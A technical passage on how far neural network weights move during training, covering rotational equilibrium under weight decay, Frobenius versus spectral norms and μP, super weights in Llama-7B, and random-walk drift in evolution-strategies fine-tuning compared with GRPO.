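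s/‖w‖ ≈ √(2ηλ) radians per step.

In this state, the rotation per step does not depend on the size of the gradient. Kosson and colleagues call the state rotational equilibrium and derived the rotation for several optimizers. For stochastic gradient descent with momentum coefficient α, it is √(2ηλ/(1 + α)). For AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, it is √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), where β₁ is the weight on past gradients in Adam's running average. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.0005, stochastic gradient descent rotates the weights by 0.57 degrees per step without momentum and by 0.42 degrees with a momentum of 0.9.

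They compared the formula with measurements on ResNet-50 and a version of GPT-2 whose weights they had made scale-invariant. With a constant learning rate, the average rotation in the scale-invariant layers converged to the predicted value. The last layer of ResNet-50, which is not scale-invariant, rotated somewhat more slowly.

Kosson and colleagues also tested whether length has any useful effect besides setting the speed of rotation. They held the length of each unit's weights fixed and rotated them at the predicted rate. A small CIFAR-10 image classifier trained this way reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.2% under AdamW and 91.1% under AdamW without weight decay. On German-to-English translation, the change at first cut a standard quality score from 34.6 to 20.0, because the original weight decay was too weak for the run to reach equilibrium. Light tuning raised the score to 34.7.

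In this theory, the rotation of the weights under AdamW depends on the product of learning rate and weight decay, but their length depends on the ratio. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., 2026) trained one language model with a learning rate of 0.002 and a decay of 0.2, and another with 0.004 and 0.1. The products are equal, and the loss curves nearly coincided. In the plotted layer, the query and key matrices were about twice as long in the second run, as the theory predicts, so the displacement was probably larger too.

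However, Kosson and colleagues found that the final accuracy of a small image classifier varied noticeably between runs with the same product of learning rate and weight decay. The learning rate also sets how fast the biases change, and weight decay is not usually applied to them.

Without weight decay there is no equilibrium. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, modelled this case for Adam, whose steps have nearly the same size whatever the gradient. If the weights start with a root-mean-square value of r₀, the size of step t relative to the weights is about

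1/√((r₀/η)² + t).

Late in training, the size of each update relative to the weights is close to 1/√t, whatever the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate then doubles the length of both the steps and the weights, so the displacement roughly doubles while the rotation per step stays the same. In experiments on language models trained without weight decay, the peak learning rate indeed had little effect on the relative size of late updates.

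### Optimizers that fix the length

Some recent methods control rotation directly. Wen and colleagues' Hyperball keeps the Frobenius norm of each main weight matrix (its Euclidean length when read as one long list of numbers) at its initial value R. Each step has length ηR, and then Hyperball projects the weights back onto the sphere of radius R. They combined Hyperball with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across the directions of a matrix. AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training text to match the resulting 1.2-billion-parameter models, but only about 10% more to match models trained using Muon with ordinary weight decay.

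On such a sphere, the displacement of a matrix is 2R sin(θ/2). Displacement and angle therefore determine each other, and displacement cannot exceed 2R.

*Muown Implicitly Performs Angular Step-size Decay* (2026) schedules the angular step and the length separately, which makes weight decay on the directions redundant. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), different conventions for weight decay can greatly change how optimizers compare, even with the same gradient updates, because decay affects the length of the weights and thus how much they rotate. Wen and colleagues also list architectures that constrain the weights, such as nGPT, a transformer that keeps the columns of its weight matrices at unit length.

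### Partly scale-invariant weights in transformers

Transformers usually place a normalization layer before a weight matrix rather than after it. Multiplying the matrix by c then multiplies its output by c, and the function stays the same only if the normalization layer's gain is divided by c. If several matrices share that gain, they must all be multiplied by c. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) explains that query and key matrices are scale-invariant in models with QK normalization, which normalizes queries and keys before comparing them.

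Wen and colleagues describe many matrices in language models as only approximately scale-invariant. They exclude gains and embeddings (the vectors that represent pieces of text) from Hyperball because their length can carry meaning. Li and Arora note that trainable biases can break scale invariance under layer normalization, whereas batch normalization removes these biases when it subtracts the mean.

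The equilibrium formula can still work for such weights. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi found that gradients in an ordinary GPT-2 had a small but consistent component along the weights, but the rotation was often close to the formula's prediction.

Even when the weights are exactly scale-invariant, a step may not be at right angles to them, because optimizers such as Adam and Muon transform the gradient. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that Muon's updates pushed the weights outward on average. Wen and colleagues show in a simplified model that momentum alone can produce this effect. The weights are partly a sum of recent updates, and momentum makes the next update resemble those earlier ones.

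An outward push slows the rotation. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) estimates the size of this effect under AdamW from c, the cosine between the weights and the outward update. The equilibrium rotation per step is about √(2ηλ) when c is much smaller than that value, and about ηλ/c when c is much larger. If ηλ is 0.0004, the rotation is about 0.028 radians per step when c is near zero and about 0.004 when c is 0.1.

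### Rotation that leaves the function unchanged

Measuring the angle between weights removes the effect of rescaling but not of other symmetries, such as the one between query and key matrices that Zhao and colleagues describe. For example, if we group the coordinates of the queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by 90 degrees, both matrices end up exactly 90 degrees from where they were, but standard attention still computes the same function.

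The effect of a given rotation also changes during training. The first gradient steps are much more strongly aligned with a layer's inputs than the random initial weights are, so early in training a small relative change in the weights causes a much larger relative change in the layer's output. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues found that in language models, the ratio of the relative output change to the relative weight change started at a value that depended on the network's width and quickly fell to about one.

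The total rotation over a run can be much larger than the angle between the first and last weights. At 0.01 radians per step, 100,000 steps add up to 1,000 radians, or about 160 full turns, but that angle cannot exceed 180 degrees. The weights may also keep turning after reaching a good direction. For a simple classifier with batch normalization and weight decay, Li and Arora proved that the angle between successive weights must repeatedly come close to √(2ηλ) or exceed it, however small the noise in the gradients.

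Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi derived their equilibrium formula for gradients that are pure noise, so random drift alone would rotate the weights at the predicted speed. Once at equilibrium, two runs with the same settings and number of steps would therefore accumulate about the same total rotation, even if only one of them learned anything.

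## Relative change and the choice of matrix norm

A displacement of 1 is large for weights of length 2 but small for weights of length 200. Researchers therefore often divide the size of the change by the size of the weights, usually one layer at a time. This relative change depends on how they measure the size of a matrix. By one common measure, it can be tiny even when the network's features have changed completely.

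### Why each layer needs its own ratio

Dividing the distance a weight matrix moves by its starting norm removes some of the arbitrariness that rescaling creates. Suppose a matrix of norm 5 moves by 1, a relative change of 20%. Multiplying the matrix by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten gives an equivalent ReLU network. In that network, a move of 1 has only a tenth of the effect, so matching the original change takes a move of 10, which is again 20%. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues prefer relative to absolute changes for this reason.

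A single ratio for the whole network, like a single angle, would mostly reflect the longest layers. A toy network from Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, multiplies its input x by two numbers, a and b. If these change by Δa and Δb, the relative change in the output is at most

(1 + |Δa|/|a|)(1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1.

Suppose a is 10 and b is 0.1, and both increase by 0.05. That is 0.5% of a but 50% of b, and the output rises by about 51%. The vector (a, b) changes by only about 0.7% of its length.

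Layers of real networks differ by similar factors. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports the ratio of the length of a layer's weights to the length of its gradient as 5.76 for the first layer of an image classifier and 1,345 for a layer near the output. With the same learning rate for both, a plain gradient step causes a relative change about 230 times larger in the first layer. The paper's optimizer, LARS, makes each layer's step proportional to the length of that layer's weights. According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), this principle influenced later optimizers for large transformers.

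Bernstein and colleagues extended the toy network's bound to networks with many layers, where the layers' factors multiply. In the simplest case, a 10% change to every layer can alter the output by up to 21% in a 2-layer network and by up to 359% in a 16-layer one. They also perturbed every layer of a 2-layer and a 16-layer digit classifier by the same relative amount. The loss and the gradient grew roughly exponentially with the size of the perturbation in the 16-layer network, and much more mildly in the 2-layer one. The same relative change per layer can therefore change the function by different amounts in networks of different depth.

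Relative change is still affected by some symmetries. Reordering a layer's units gives a relative change of about 140%, and doubling the length of scale-invariant weights gives one of 100%.

### Frobenius and spectral norms

The displacement of one weight matrix is the Frobenius norm (written ‖·‖_F) of its change. The spectral norm of a matrix A is instead the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector:

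‖A‖₂ = max ‖Av‖/‖v‖, over all nonzero vectors v.

Any matrix A stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by factors called its singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has a spectral norm of 4 and a Frobenius norm of 5. The squared ratio of the two norms, ‖A‖_F²/‖A‖₂², is the stable rank, a rough count of the directions that the matrix stretches strongly.

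A typical initialization of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W uses independent random entries with mean zero and variance 1/4,096. The 16.8 million squared entries add up to about 4,096, so the Frobenius norm of W is about 64. Its spectral norm is about (√4,096 + √4,096)/64 = 2, by a standard result on random matrices, so its stable rank is about 1,024. If the entries of the layer's input h have a typical size of 1, then h and the output Wh both have length about 64.

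We now add an update ΔW with a Frobenius norm of 1. It could be a rank-one matrix that responds only to the direction of h, ΔW = uhᵀ/64, where u is a vector of length 1. Its spectral norm is also 1, and it adds 64u to the output, a vector as long as the original output. The update could also be a random matrix with entries of magnitude about 1/4,096. The effects of these entries on the output mostly cancel, so the output moves by only about 1.

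| Update with Frobenius norm 1 | Relative Frobenius change | Relative spectral change | Relative change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one, aligned with the input | 1.6% | 50% | 100% |
| Random | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Both updates move the weights the same distance, but their effects on this input differ by a factor of 64. A random update would need a Frobenius norm of 64, as large as that of W itself, to change the output as much as the aligned one does.

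### Why gradient updates line up with a layer's inputs

Gradient descent produces updates of the aligned kind, at least at first. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output, a step on a single example changes the layer's weights by

ΔW = −η g hᵀ.

Each row of this matrix is a multiple of the input h, so the matrix has rank one and acts only on the component of an input along h. On the same example, the update changes the output by −η g‖h‖². This vector has length ‖ΔW‖₂‖h‖, the largest change that any matrix with this spectral norm could produce for the input h.

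A step on a batch averages many such matrices, so its rank can be as high as the number of examples. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, computed gradient steps on small photographs for networks with hidden layers 300 units wide. The stable rank of these steps could have been as high as 300, but even for large batches it stayed below 10, and the alignment between the update and the layer's inputs did not fall much.

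### The spectral condition

Yang and colleagues asked how large weights and updates should be for a network to learn features at any width. They define feature learning to mean that, in every hidden layer, the typical entry of the feature vector and its typical change after a gradient step are both of order 1. That is, neither size grows or shrinks as the network gets wider. For a layer with n units, the feature vector and its change must then each have a length of order √n.

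Their spectral condition guarantees this. For a weight matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, it requires

‖W‖₂ and ‖ΔW‖₂ both of order √(n_out/n_in).

For a square matrix, both norms should be of order 1 whatever the width.

The derivation is short for a network without activation functions that takes one step on one example. Suppose a layer receives the features h, and the step changes them by Δh because earlier layers have also moved. The layer's output becomes (W + ΔW)(h + Δh), so it changes by

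ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh.

A matrix can stretch a vector by at most its spectral norm. Under the condition, each of the three terms therefore has length at most of order √(n_out/n_in) × √n_in = √n_out, so the change is not too large.

The change is not too small either. The update lines up perfectly with h, so the term ΔW h has length ‖ΔW‖₂‖h‖, which is of order √n_out. The whole change is therefore of that order unless the other two terms cancel it. The initial features also have the right size, because a random matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs stretches a typical vector by a factor comparable to its spectral norm. In the 4,096 example, it stretches h by a factor of about 1, half its spectral norm of 2. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn.

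To cover ordinary training, Yang and colleagues assume that later updates do not cancel earlier ones, that activation functions roughly preserve the size of the features, and that the batch size does not grow with width. They extend the result to Adam with a harder argument. Other choices can satisfy their definition of feature learning, for example by training only the first layer. But Yang and colleagues prove that their choice is maximal, since training blows up in wide networks if the weights or updates exceed it.

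### What happens as networks get wider

A parametrization is a rule for how each layer's initial weights and learning rate depend on width. Yang and colleagues compared two. The neural tangent parametrization comes from neural tangent kernel theory, in which very wide networks train lazily. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, meets the spectral condition. At a width of 4,096 units, the μP network's last-layer weights started 64 times smaller than the neural tangent network's, and the μP network's middle layer had a learning rate 4,096 times larger.

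They trained networks with three weight matrices to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 small photographs. The widths ranged from 16 to 4,096 units, and after 10,000 steps every width had reached an average training loss below 0.01. For the middle layer of a network of width n, the measured and predicted changes between the start and end of training scale as follows:

| Relative change over training | Neural tangent parametrization | μP |
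|---|---|---|
| Features | 1/√n | Constant |
| Weights, spectral norm | 1/√n | Constant |
| Weights, Frobenius norm | 1/n | 1/√n |

Under both rules, the relative spectral change follows the change in features, while the relative Frobenius change shrinks as the network gets wider. The relative Frobenius change should fall by a factor of about 16 between the narrowest and the widest μP network, although the features of the two networks change by the same amount.

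The Frobenius change can vanish in this way because it compares the update with every direction of the initial matrix. A random n by n matrix stretches a large share of its n directions by a factor of order 1, so its Frobenius norm grows as √n. The training inputs vary strongly in only a few directions, and changing how the matrix acts on those few can change all the features. Widening the network adds directions in which the data barely vary, which increases the norm of the initial matrix, but the update does not need to grow with it. The change per weight, which Jesus and colleagues used as their measure, shrinks even faster in a μP middle layer, as 1/n.

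This weakens a common argument that wide networks train lazily. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained networks of varying width n on 128 images of digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative Frobenius change fell as 1/√n in the input and output layers and as 1/n in the layers between. They also proved that sufficiently wide networks, trained with a small enough learning rate, stay close to their linear approximation at initialization. Yang and colleagues do not dispute that proof, and in their own experiment the features of neural tangent networks changed less as width increased. But they object to treating the small Frobenius change by itself as evidence of lazy training, because it also occurs in networks that learn features fully. The change falls at different rates in the two parametrizations, but detecting this requires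 training at several widths.

A small relative Frobenius change is therefore not enough to support Wentworth's argument, which infers from the small movement of the weights that a linear approximation is good. In the 4,096 example, an update of 1.6% in the Frobenius norm adds a vector to the layer's output that is as long as the output itself. A later layer that receives such a different input can behave quite differently from its linear approximation.

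### From Frobenius to spectral optimizers

Bernstein and colleagues derived their 2020 bound for the Frobenius norm and used it to build an optimizer, Fromage, which limits each layer's relative Frobenius change per step. Fromage resembles LARS but also divides the weights by √(1 + η²) after each step, because a gradient step of relative size η lengthens scale-invariant weights by that factor. LARS lacks this correction, and some of these weights grew under it until they overflowed.

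The proof of the bound assumes that neither the matrices nor their updates stretch some directions far more than others. A rank-one update violates this assumption completely, because it stretches one direction and sends every perpendicular direction to zero. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption may fail, but argued that a little noise in the updates would often restore it. Three years later, Bernstein and two others called the assumption the flaw in that analysis. Under the corrected rule, the relative Frobenius change of an n by n matrix must shrink as 1/√n for features to change properly.

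Optimizers based on the spectral norm have since become a distinct and increasingly popular class, according to *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026). The best known is Muon. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) justifies this choice of norm on the grounds that, adjusted for the layer's dimensions, it measures the largest output change an update can cause relative to the size of the input features. Muon replaces each update with an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. *Extending μP* (2026) explains that multiplying this matrix by √(n_out/n_in) satisfies the spectral condition, so the learning rate needs no further adjustment for width. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) adds that, in moderately large models, controlling the spectral norm of the updates is enough, without also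 normalizing the weights.

Muon also changes how displacement in weight space relates to change in a layer's output. A 4,096 by 4,096 orthogonal matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 64. A Muon step, which is close to orthogonal, can therefore move the weights 64 times as far as a rank-one step with the same spectral norm. A model trained with Muon and one trained with plain gradient descent could thus have very different displacements even if a typical layer's output changed by the same amount in both.

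### Alignment later in training

The spectral argument depends on how well updates line up with inputs, and this can change during training. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues express the dependence through two alignments. The update alignment is ‖ΔW h‖/(‖ΔW‖_F‖h‖), and the weight alignment is the same formula with W in place of ΔW. Then

relative change in output = (update alignment / weight alignment) × relative Frobenius change.

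In the 4,096 example, the weight alignment is 1/64. The aligned update has an alignment of 1, so its effect on the output is 64 times its relative Frobenius change. The random update has an alignment of 1/64, the same as the weights, so its effect on the output equals its relative Frobenius change.

In Kosson, Welborn and colleagues' language models, this factor soon fell to about one, whatever the width. They attribute the fall to updates becoming less aligned, which can happen when the batch is large relative to the network's width. Yang and colleagues had assumed that the batch size stays fixed as width grows. So for single steps in most of a language model's training, the relative Frobenius change is a better guide to the change in a layer's output than the spectral argument suggests.

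The same need not hold for the total change over a run, since successive steps can add up in some directions and cancel in others. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) measured the total weight change in several norms for networks whose width was proportional to the amount of training data. The Frobenius and spectral norms of the change were of the same order. A change spread over many directions would have a Frobenius norm much larger than its spectral norm, so the paper suggests that training added a low-rank matrix to the initial weights.

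### Resetting trained layers

Another way to test whether a layer's movement mattered is to undo it. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers, reset one layer at a time to its initial values, and measured the test error without retraining. If a layer's displacement reflected its importance, resetting the layers that had moved farthest should have increased the error most.

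In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 256 units, resetting the first layer ruined the network, while resetting any other layer made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer had moved, both as a root-mean-square change per weight and as the largest change in any single weight. Neither distance was obviously related to the damage from resetting the layer.

Results for larger networks were mixed. In VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10, the layers that could be reset safely had moved less by the root-mean-square measure, but some contained large changes to individual weights. ResNet50 showed a weak correlation in the same direction when trained without weight decay or batch normalization. With both, the pattern was less clear. Distance therefore gives some indication of which layers matter, but not a reliable one.

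Zhang and colleagues also replaced layers with a fresh random draw instead of their original initial values. In the digit classifier, this reduced accuracy to chance whichever layer they replaced. Distance could help explain why the two replacements had different effects, since a fresh draw is unrelated to the trained weights and may lie much farther from them than the original initialization does. However, many blocks of the ResNets tolerated even fresh random weights. These blocks have a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this connection dominates what the block itself computes.

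Layers that can each be reset safely on their own cannot always be reset together. In ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, resetting one such block raised the test error from 8.5% to only 8.7% on average, but resetting all of them together damaged the network badly. With a better choice of blocks, Zhang and colleagues could reset about half of the layers at once. Whether a layer's movement is necessary evidently depends on whether the other layers keep theirs.

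In the experiments, some layers of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay and batch normalization were farther from initialization after the first pass through the data than at the end of training. Their final displacement therefore also understates how far they moved. Setting a layer to its weights from that early point often did more harm than setting it to its random initial weights.

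### Super weights

The most extreme mismatch between distance and importance involves single weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one weight among the roughly seven billion in Llama-7B whose removal stops the model from producing sensible text. They call it a super weight. They compared the effect of setting it to zero with that of zeroing 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model apart from the super weight:

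| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is guessing among, so lower is better. Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight. If all 7,000 were about its size, zeroing them would move the model about 84 (√7,000) times as far as zeroing the super weight alone.

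The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an input that is already unusually large. The product is an enormous activation, which skip connections carry through the rest of the model. Removing the weight makes common words such as "the" much more likely. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

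In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models for which Yu and colleagues had published the locations of super weights. Perplexity rose by a factor of hundreds or more in all five. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight cut accuracy on a science quiz from 80% to 26%, about the score from guessing. Subramanian and colleagues then zeroed two of the largest weights in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues locate them by spikes in the activations, not by the size of the weights.

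Training can do similar damage. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 super-weight positions in a model with 1.3 billion weights, its accuracy on the quiz fell from 61% to 26%. When they trained 4,096 random positions in the same layers, accuracy rose to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once.

The spectral norm cannot single out a super weight either. Zeroing one weight changes one entry of a matrix, so the Frobenius and spectral norms of the change both equal the size of that weight. Each relative measure therefore gives the same value for zeroing either of two weights of equal size in the same matrix, even if the model collapses without one and works normally without the other. The spectral norm gives the largest effect a change could have on any input of a given length, but the actual effect depends on the inputs that reach the layer.

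## Random drift and long distances in language model fine-tuning

Two fine-tuning methods can bring a language model to the same accuracy but leave it at very different distances from its starting weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies (ES), which tries random changes to the weights without computing a gradient. ES moved the weights about 90 times as far, and nearly all of that distance was random drift.

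### How GRPO and evolution strategies work

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method for tasks whose answers a program can check. Each step has three parts:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the program rewards each one, for example with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
2. Each response receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
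3. A gradient step makes the text of responses with positive advantages more probable and the text of the others less probable. A cap removes the incentive to change any probability too much at once.

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct responses then have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the prompt has no effect on the weights.

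ES compares altered copies of the model instead of responses from one model:

1. The algorithm makes N copies of the current weights θ and adds random noise to every weight. Copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where each entry of εᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Each copy answers the prompts and earns a reward Rᵢ.
3. The algorithm converts the rewards to scores Zᵢ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
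4. It then moves the weights by an average of the perturbations, weighted by their scores:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where α is the step size.

Suppose a model has two weights, only the first weight affects the reward, and the population is two. If the copy with perturbation (1, 2) does better than the copy with perturbation (−1, 1), their scores are 1 and −1. The step is (α/2) × [(1, 2) − (−1, 1)] = α × (1, 0.5). The first weight moves in the helpful direction, but the second weight also moves, even though it doesn't affect the reward.

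### Equal accuracy at very different distances

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on 200 examples from each of four tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a target value. The others were mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. ES used 30 copies per step, with σ = 0.0015 and α = 0.00075. GRPO used eight responses per prompt and no penalty for departing from the original model. Training on each task separately gave these accuracies:

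| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

With 100 steps, ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO and did slightly better on three tasks but clearly worse on chemistry. With 300 steps, it used about 11 times as much and did better than GRPO on all four.

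Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, using 100 ES steps for each. After Countdown, the displacement was 87.28 under ES and 1.00 under GRPO. The two updates were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Random directions in four billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, so this small overlap was probably not pure chance. The two methods improved the model by the same amount, but ES moved only about 0.009 along GRPO's direction, less than 1% as far as GRPO did.

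The two solutions were nevertheless linearly connected. Hoy and colleagues tested the models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the line between them, and accuracy never dropped sharply. Some of these intermediate models did better than both original solutions.

They also moved the original model along each update's direction and measured its accuracy. Along GRPO's direction, accuracy rose within a very short distance and fell soon after passing the trained model. Along the ES direction, it rose gradually over a much longer distance. A displacement of 1 could therefore cover almost all of training along GRPO's direction but barely change accuracy along the ES direction.

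The choice of norm accounts for part of the gap. After training on Countdown, the average stable rank of the changes to the weight matrices was 1,100 under ES and 60 under GRPO, so ES spread its changes over many more directions. If every matrix had these average stable ranks, a ratio of 87 in the Frobenius norm would correspond to a ratio of about 20 in the spectral norm.

### A formula for the drift

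Hoy and colleagues derived how far ES would move if no weight affected the reward. The step for a single weight is then (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise added to that weight in copy i. This noise is unrelated to the scores, so the step is zero on average and has variance

(α²/N²) Σ Zᵢ².

The scores have a mean square of 1 by construction, so their squares add up to N and the variance is α²/N. With d weights, the expected squared length of a step is α²d/N. Successive steps are independent, so the products between them average zero and their squared lengths add up. After T steps,

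squared displacement ≈ α²Td/N.

This is a random walk. With a step size of 0.00075, 100 steps, four billion weights and a population of 30, the squared displacement is

0.00075² × 100 × 4,000,000,000 / 30 = 7,500,

which gives a displacement of about 87. After 400 steps, the squared displacement is 30,000 and the displacement is about 173. The formula matches the measurements closely at every stage of the sequence:

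| After training on | ES steps so far | ES, formula | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula does not depend on the reward. If the scores had been random numbers, ES would have moved about as far and learned nothing. Its displacement reflects the step size, number of steps, model size and population size, all of which the researchers knew before training began. The same is true of Kosson and colleagues' formula for rotational equilibrium.

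Some of the movement must have been useful, because accuracy rose. Hoy and colleagues estimated the useful part for a reward that changes linearly with the weights. The average step along the gradient is then at most α long, so 100 steps in a constant direction would cover at most 0.075. The random part of a single step is about 8.7 long. In this idealized case, the useful movement makes up less than 0.1% of the final displacement.

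In a longer run of 500 steps on one task, the squared displacement grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps. Its rate was 96.4% of the predicted rate for Qwen3-4B and 102.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family. The large weight matrices all stayed within 10% of the prediction. The normalization layers' gains did not follow the prediction, and many moved quickly at first and then levelled off. Hoy and colleagues attribute this to the reward holding these weights in place, which would not happen to a weight that had no effect.

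GRPO's displacement levelled off within about 50 steps. By step 79, ES had moved the Qwen weights about 72 times as far as GRPO had. Hoy and colleagues write that ES moved them 5,200 times farther, but that figure is the ratio of the squared distances.

### Path length and displacement

The path length of a training run is the sum of the lengths of its steps. It equals the displacement only if every step points the same way, as in the two-weight model, where gradient descent moved in a straight line. If a run leaves its starting weights and then returns to them, its path length is positive but its displacement is zero.

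In the Countdown run, 100 ES steps of about 8.7 add up to a path of about 870, ten times the displacement. In a random walk with equal steps, path length grows in proportion to the number of steps T, but displacement grows as √T. After 400 steps, the path is about 3,500, 20 times the displacement.

Displacement can grow even more slowly than this. In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry found that the displacement of image classifiers grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps during the early, high-learning-rate phase of training. They compared training to a random walk over a rugged landscape, where getting farther away requires crossing higher barriers and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. They argued from this that networks trained on large batches had generalized worse because they took fewer steps, and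 that longer training could close the gap.

These growth laws give very different distances over a long run. Between step 1,000 and step 100,000, distance from the start grows by a factor of 100 for a run that moves in a straight line at constant speed, 10 for a random walk, and only about 1.67 if distance is exactly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. A network can therefore keep moving for a very long time and still end close to its initialization.

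Path length isn't a reliable measure of search either. Most of the ES path is drift in weights that hardly affect the reward, and a run with meaningless rewards would have a path just as long.

Neither quantity includes the copies that ES tested. Over 100 steps, ES scored 3,000 copies, each about σ√d = 95 away from the current weights. That is farther than the model itself moved over the whole run of 100 steps. By Demski's criteria, ES is closer to pure selection than gradient descent is, because it constructs many candidates and scores each one. Its displacement measures only how far the weighted averages of these candidates moved the model.

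### Whether the extra distance was harmless

If the drift changed only weights that don't affect the model's outputs, ES would have altered those outputs no more than GRPO did. After training on Countdown, ES had moved 87 times as far as GRPO but had altered the model's outputs on that task less. The KL divergence between the new and old models' outputs was 0.21 nats for ES and 0.38 for GRPO.

ES usually changed the model's outputs more than GRPO did on tasks other than the one being trained. Countdown training shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.13 nats under ES and 0.04 under GRPO. The mathematics training that followed shifted them by a further 0.62 nats under ES and only 0.01 under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues also divided the average shift on the other three tasks by the shift on the task being trained. This ratio was 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, but it varied a lot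 between the three random seeds, especially for ES.

Even the on-task comparison depended on the task. In the median run, ES changed outputs less than GRPO on Countdown and BoolQ but more on mathematics and chemistry.

The drift also seems to have reduced the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the ES model's accuracy fell after every task, from 77.5% to 73.8% in total, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES instead raised accuracy from 79.7% to 81.9%, and GRPO lowered it to 78.4%.

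A weight that does not matter for Countdown may still matter for other tasks, and the Countdown reward does not keep it in place. In another test that supports this explanation, Hoy and colleagues moved a model in random directions, and its held-out scores fell about as much as when they moved it the same distance along the ES direction. Moving it along GRPO's direction lowered these scores more per unit of distance, but GRPO moved far less.

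Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported a larger loss in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations for short descriptions. Under ES, nearly all the improvement on Countdown came by step 200, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable throughout.

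A random walk would explain why the forgetting continued after the learning had stopped. With Abdi and colleagues' settings, a step size of 0.0005 and a population of 30, the formula gives a displacement of about 50 after 200 steps and 79 after 500. The model would have kept drifting at the same rate without improving further on Countdown.

They measured a displacement about a thousand times larger for ES than for GRPO after 500 steps, and concluded that these large, dense changes caused the forgetting. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance, because the two methods differ in many other ways and this GRPO run included a small penalty for departing from the original model's outputs.

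Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, disputed the conclusion. They trained four models on larger sets of mathematics problems, and ES moved them 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, or 1.9% to 4.2% of the length of the original weights. The models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. For the three models trained on grade-school problems, they measured how often at least one of 32 answers was correct on five held-out tasks. The average rate rose under ES for every model and fell under GRPO. They suggested that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its small training set, and pointed out that the earlier evidence came from one model, one training task and one held-out test.

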